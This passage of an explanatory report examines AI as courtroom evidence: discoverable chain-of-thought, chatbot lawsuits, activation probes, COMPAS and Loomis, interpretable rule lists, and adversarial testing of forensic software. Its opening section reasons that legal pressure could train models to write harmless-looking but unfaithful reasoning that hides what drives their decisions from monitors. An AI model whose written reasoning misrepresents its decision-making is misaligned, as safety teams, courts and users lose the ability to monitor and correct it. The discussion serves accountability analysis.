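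If an opponent can demand a model's written reasoning in discovery, a company has an incentive to train the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Google's result suggests that such training could make the reasoning less faithful. This is an inference from one accidental penalty, and no one has observed a company training a model this way for legal reasons.

Company lawyers advise employees to be careful what they put in emails, and an employee may then make the same decision but write less about it. Training could have the same effect on every decision a model makes. The company might not intend this, since an engineer who penalises "legally risky language" may believe he is teaching the model to behave better.

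Rule 37(e) would probably not help a plaintiff much, because it does not cover a sentence the model never wrote. The plaintiff would have to look for evidence of the training itself. Records of a penalty on the model's written reasoning, or emails about why someone added the penalty, could be very damaging, so a company that deliberately trained a model this way would be taking a risk.

Companies also have reasons not to train a model on how its reasoning looks. Their own safety teams read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a defendant whose model wrote honest, ordinary reasons would want to show them to a jury. A judge could strengthen that second reason by giving written reasoning little weight unless the company proves that it did no such training and that the reasoning passed planted-hint tests. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues more generally that AI that cannot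 be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of scrutiny.

### What chatbot suits have obtained

The best-known chatbot lawsuits have so far focused on users' conversations with the chatbots rather than on the models' reasoning. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the conversations.

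In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. Their complaint relies on the many conversations they found on his phone and on OpenAI's own monitoring, which they say flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

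Both sides can use the same transcript because it is direct evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and nobody has to trust an account of why they wrote it. The motives at issue in *Raine* are those of people at OpenAI, whom the parents accuse of weakening safeguards to keep users engaged. The usual evidence for such motives is internal documents and testimony.

The copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers has gone furthest in obtaining logs. OpenAI's general duty to keep every new conversation ended in September 2025. In November, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search the sample for relevant ones instead. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers want to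 see how often ChatGPT's outputs reproduce their work, and a large sample is well suited to measuring that.

The model in *Raine*, GPT-4o, did not write a separate chain of thought, so there was none to request. Newer models can write one, but developers often show users only a summary, so a family with a complete copy of the chat might still lack the original text. They would have to request it from the company, which might not have kept it.

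### Evidence from inside the network

A model's activations are the numbers that its network computes while it processes a text. OpenAI lists activations and actions as things that monitors can examine besides written reasoning. Activations are attractive to a court as evidence because they are part of the computation that produced the answer. But people can't read them without a tool, and an expert has to persuade the judge that the tool works.

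The simplest such tool is a probe. Reyes's expert would collect the activations for thousands of applicants whose race is known, and train a small model to predict race from them:

*score* = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the list of activations for one applicant, **w** is the list of weights the probe gives them, and *b* is a constant. A high score means the applicant probably belongs to one group.

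If the probe is right 90 percent of the time, the network's activations contain information about race. That doesn't show that the network used the information, any more than a loan officer who can see an applicant must have discriminated. To test for use, the expert could remove the information and rerun the applications. If **v** is the direction in the activations that tracks race, scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

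**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

If 40 of 200 refusals become approvals after this change, that is evidence that the model relied on race. But the change may have disturbed other information too, so the expert should remove some random directions of the same kind. If removing those also reverses 35 refusals, the first result is little evidence of reliance on race.

No court seems to have issued a reported decision weighing evidence of this kind. One reason is that the expert needs the model's weights or a developer willing to run the analysis, and few plaintiffs have obtained either. Another is that a judge would ask for the probe's error rate, which is easier to measure for an applicant's recorded race than for a model's supposed intention to deceive. A probe meant to detect when a model is lying might also face the objection that kept lie detector evidence out in *Frye*.

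## Should courts require interpretable models or accept well-tested opaque ones?

Courts have good reason to require an interpretable model when one predicts about as well as an opaque one, which seems common for scores based on a person's age and criminal record. For recognizing faces and voices there may be no such model, and testing on cases like the defendant's is a better safeguard. Much of the debate has centred on COMPAS, the risk score in *State v. Loomis*.

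### What *Loomis* allowed

According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rate risk from one to ten on three scales. All three were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

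Loomis objected that the COMPAS formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. But he could not check how the formula weighed those answers. The two sides disagreed even on how it used his sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate.

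The court let judges consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, which is hard to reconcile with using it to keep people out of prison. The score cannot be the deciding factor in a decision about supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

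Any report with a COMPAS score must now carry these warnings:

- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
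- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who is warned that a COMPAS score may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know how many points to subtract. Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide whether COMPAS would pass Daubert, since the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. It also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called that a mistake, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get".

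### Three rules that predicted about as well

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a simple alternative to COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

*share of wrong predictions* + *λ* × *number of rules*

The researchers set *λ* at 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. CORELS also proves that no other list of the candidate rules scores better on the data it learned from. In most of their tests it found a list that predicts a new charge within two years for:

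- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no new charge for everyone else. The data covered 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues built a list from nine tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge.

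Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody would be charged again would have been right for about 54 percent of these people. The comparison somewhat favours the rule lists, because CORELS was trained on data from the same county and reducing COMPAS's ten levels to two discards information. The comparison is still good evidence that Broward County did not need a secret formula to predict new charges this well.

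The lists also help explain a dispute about race. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. The rule lists had a similar gap even though they did not use race. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences (4.4 on average, against 2.6), and anyone who reads the rules can see how those differences would matter.

A readable rule can still be arbitrary. In about three of the ten tests, CORELS added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get opposite predictions depending on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend using these particular rule lists.

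### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who worked on CORELS, generalised from results like this one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that accuracy and interpretability usually do not conflict when the data are structured, meaning that they fit in a table with meaningful columns such as age or missed payments. When the two do not conflict, relying on a post-hoc explanation is an unnecessary risk, because the explanation may misdescribe the opaque model and an interpretable model would have been as accurate.

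Rudin's theoretical argument is that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data, and if that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This isn't guaranteed, so someone has to look for a simple model on each new problem. In a 2018 contest, the credit scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable model instead, which performed as well and won a prize. Dana Reyes's lender may not have needed a neural network either.

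Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS collects more than 130 answers. If clerks get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent if the form asks only for age, sex and prior offences. Not all of those mistakes affect every score, though. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the COMPAS violence score uses at most 26 of the answers, and about 23 percent of forms would have a mistake in those 26. Their earlier paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), lists people who had low violence scores despite significant criminal records. Without the formula, an outsider can't easily tell whether a clerk made a mistake or COMPAS gave those records little weight.

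COMPAS is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin and colleagues report that its vendor described it as simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. A judge could have made COMPAS largely interpretable by ordering the vendor to disclose the formula.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A judge could easily use the weaker rule by comparing the two accuracy figures. A vendor would have little incentive to build a strong interpretable model that competes with its own product, but it would risk embarrassment if an opposing expert built a better one.

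### A right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, want courts and legislatures to go further in criminal cases by making the government justify any AI that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand. The presumption would favor "glass box" AI, which people can fully interpret, but prosecutors could overcome it with strong evidence. They argue that criminal justice data contain many errors, which lawyers and judges will not detect if they cannot interpret the model.

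*Loomis* supports their argument about judges. The trial judge cited both Loomis's criminal history and his COMPAS scores. If the scores mostly reflected that history, the judge counted it twice. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, citing the vendor's guide, believed the scores did mostly reflect it, but Rudin writes that COMPAS does not seem to depend heavily on criminal history. Without the formula, the judge could not know how much the scores added to the facts already in the file.

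Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge deciding without data is also a black box, and probably a less consistent one than a risk score. They do not conclude that judges should stop using the scores.

### Images, audio and language

The evidence for interpretable models is much thinner for data that are not in tables. For images, Rudin describes a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of photographs it learned from, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on, though harder to train. A viewer can see which parts the network compared but may not know why it treats two heads as alike, because the network also learned its own measure of similarity. If the image were of a suspect's face, the defence would probably want to question that measure most.

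Courts often have no interpretable alternative for this kind of evidence. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, write that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and able to produce a likelihood ratio. They add that many tests have found deep learning better than people at recognising faces. If a court excluded a deep learning system, the comparison would probably fall to a human examiner, who could give reasons but might be wrong more often.

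Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. A short list of rules might sort emails by the words they contain, but nobody has a readable model that can summarise a thousand pages as a large language model does. A strict right to interpretable AI would therefore work well for risk scores but exclude much of the AI that courts are starting to see.

### Who pays, and what if the data are bad?

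Interpretable models often take more expert time to build, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations lack the staff. She thinks the extra work is worth it to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high. That may be true overall, but the vendor has to pay for work that protects prisoners from the model's flaws. A vendor also can't charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

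A free model also needs maintenance. The Wisconsin court wanted risk tools retested as populations change, and a county that replaced COMPAS with a rule list would have to organise the retesting itself.

An interpretable model can also be built on bad data, as Idaho's simple budget tool was. Angelino and colleagues measured reoffending by new criminal charges, which don't always match the crimes people commit. Suppose two 30-year-olds each commit six offences, but one lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood and has four charges, while the other has two. The rule that flags people with more than three prior offences would flag only the first. Police are also more likely to charge that person again, so the unequal treatment could look like an accurate prediction in a validation study.

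A readable rule helps because it lets a defence lawyer argue that two of the four charges did not lead to convictions, although it does not correct the data. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure, but they did not have complete conviction records.

### Reliance without an explanation

Durán and colleagues argue that courts can rely on an opaque program if they have good reason to think it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. People use weather forecasts in the same way, without understanding how meteorologists calculate the chance of rain.

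Accuracy alone is not enough for Durán and colleagues. They discuss a 2016 study that reported that a program could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 90 percent accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and the others from the web, so the program may have detected differences between the photographs rather than between the faces. There was also no sound theory of why faces should reveal criminality. Durán and colleagues therefore look for three kinds of support: technical tests, a scientific basis for the task, and acceptance through peer review, professional standards and certified experts.

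For a voice comparison, the expert collects recordings of known speakers made under conditions like those in the case, with similar noise, language and equipment. The program scores pairs from the same speaker and pairs from different speakers. The expert then calculates

*LR* = *how common the case's score is among same-speaker pairs* / *how common it is among different-speaker pairs*

If scores close to the one in the case turn up in 12 percent of same-speaker pairs and 0.1 percent of different-speaker pairs, the likelihood ratio is 120. But if the expert overlooked that the threatening call came over a bad line, and the figures for bad lines are 4 percent and 0.4 percent, the correct ratio is only 10. The expert tests the whole method on other pairs, also recorded under the conditions of the case. Nobody needs to explain the network, but the ratio can be badly wrong if the recordings don't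 match those conditions.

Durán and colleagues admit that there is no objective way to weigh the different kinds of support. They expect judges and jurors to rely mainly on peer review, certification and general acceptance, because these are the easiest to check. This reliance is a weakness because acceptance can spread without much new evidence, as the New Jersey court found with TrueAllele.

### What an average hides from a defendant

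Even an accurate error rate from a large study may not apply to the person on trial. Suppose a laboratory tests a DNA program on 1,000 mixtures, and the program is wrong on 9 of the 900 with two contributors and 20 of the 100 with four. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent, but the rate is 20 percent for a defendant whose sample has four contributors. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*: a program that is always right on 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong on the rest.

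An interpretable model has the same problem. The rule lists made wrong predictions for a third of the people in Broward County, and no one could have learned from reading the rules whether they were in that third. But a defendant can at least see which group the rule puts him in and explain why he is different. With an opaque model, he needs test results for people like him or samples like his.

### Letting the defence choose the test

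Abebe and colleagues propose a way to get those results, which they call robust adversarial testing. It has three steps:

1. Gather cases with known answers, usually from existing validation studies.
2. Let the defence choose groups of cases that resemble the defendant's.
3. Let the defence choose a measure of performance and the lowest acceptable result, guided by what specialists accept.

The program passes only if it does well enough on every group. In symbols, a program *A* passes if

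check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*

where *F* is the set of groups the defence chose and *Q* is one of them.

Their main example is a mixture with two contributors and between 100 and 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). A particular manufacturer's equipment analysed it, and one person probably contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other. The defence picks three groups of two-person mixtures, each sharing one more of these features. Suppose it also sets a limit of 2 percent on how often the program may wrongly include someone, and gets these results:

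| Two-person mixtures with | Wrong inclusions (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 picograms of DNA | 0.5% | Pass |
| The same maker's equipment | 0.8% | Pass |
| A contributor ratio between 2:1 and 4:1 | 6% | Fail |

The program fails even if its error rate across the whole database is only 1 percent. It would also fail if the third group had just 15 mixtures and no errors, because the true error rate could still be nearly 20 percent. Abebe and colleagues accept this result, since a lack of relevant data suggests nobody has properly validated the program for such a case. COMPAS might have failed for the same reason in 2016, when there was no validation study for Wisconsin.

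The defence could abuse this freedom. DNA programs have more than 20 features that affect their performance, and 20 features make 190 possible pairs to test. If a sound program had a 5 percent chance of failing each test by bad luck, it would fail nine or ten of the 190 on average. A judge should therefore ask how many groups the defence tried, just as a lender's expert should have to say how many explanation methods he tried. Abebe and colleagues warn that demanding too many tests, or very narrow ones, could rule out all statistical software. They note that the rules of evidence exclude irrelevant tests, but their method does not settle what happens when prosecutors dispute the defence's choices.

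The bigger obstacle is practical, because the defence needs a working copy of the program, test data and someone who can run it. Few defendants get as much access as Hunter Anderson's lawyers had. Abebe and colleagues want researchers to publish ready-made testing tools and sworn statements about each program's known faults. They also want governments to fund technical staff in public defenders' offices. The Legal Aid Society in New York City already has a unit where technologists work with defence lawyers.

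### Comparing the three approaches

| | Interpretable model | Documented reliability | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a judge can check | The rule and how it applies to the defendant | Validation studies, standards and the expert's qualifications | Error rates on similar cases, and how the defence chose them |
| What a juror can follow | Every step, if the model is short | That specialists trust the program, and why | How often it failed on similar cases |
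| What a vendor must build | A simpler model, or a disclosed formula | A testing programme with studies that outsiders can repeat | A copy the defence can run, and enough varied test data |

Adversarial testing probably gives jurors the most useful fact about an opaque program. A result such as "it was wrong on 9 of 150 samples like this one" is a frequency, and mock jurors have understood frequencies better than probabilities. However, adversarial testing also depends more on a well-funded defence than the other approaches do. Documented reliability leaves more of the work to the vendor and the expert, but it may give a defendant only a reassuring average.

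Courts can combine these approaches. A readable risk score should still have to pass tests on people like the defendant, because reading it doesn't reveal its error rate. A judge could accept a face or voice comparison without an explanation, but require test results from similar recordings and let the defence run its own tests.

Existing rules lean towards testing. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) reports that the UK's 2023 statutory forensic code requires laboratories to show that their methods are valid and to keep records that let another competent practitioner reproduce the work. It also reports that the EU's AI Act treats forensic and law enforcement AI as high risk and requires human control, documentation and transparency. The National Law Review reported in July that a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk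 duties until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the draft note to proposed Rule 707 also leans towards testing.
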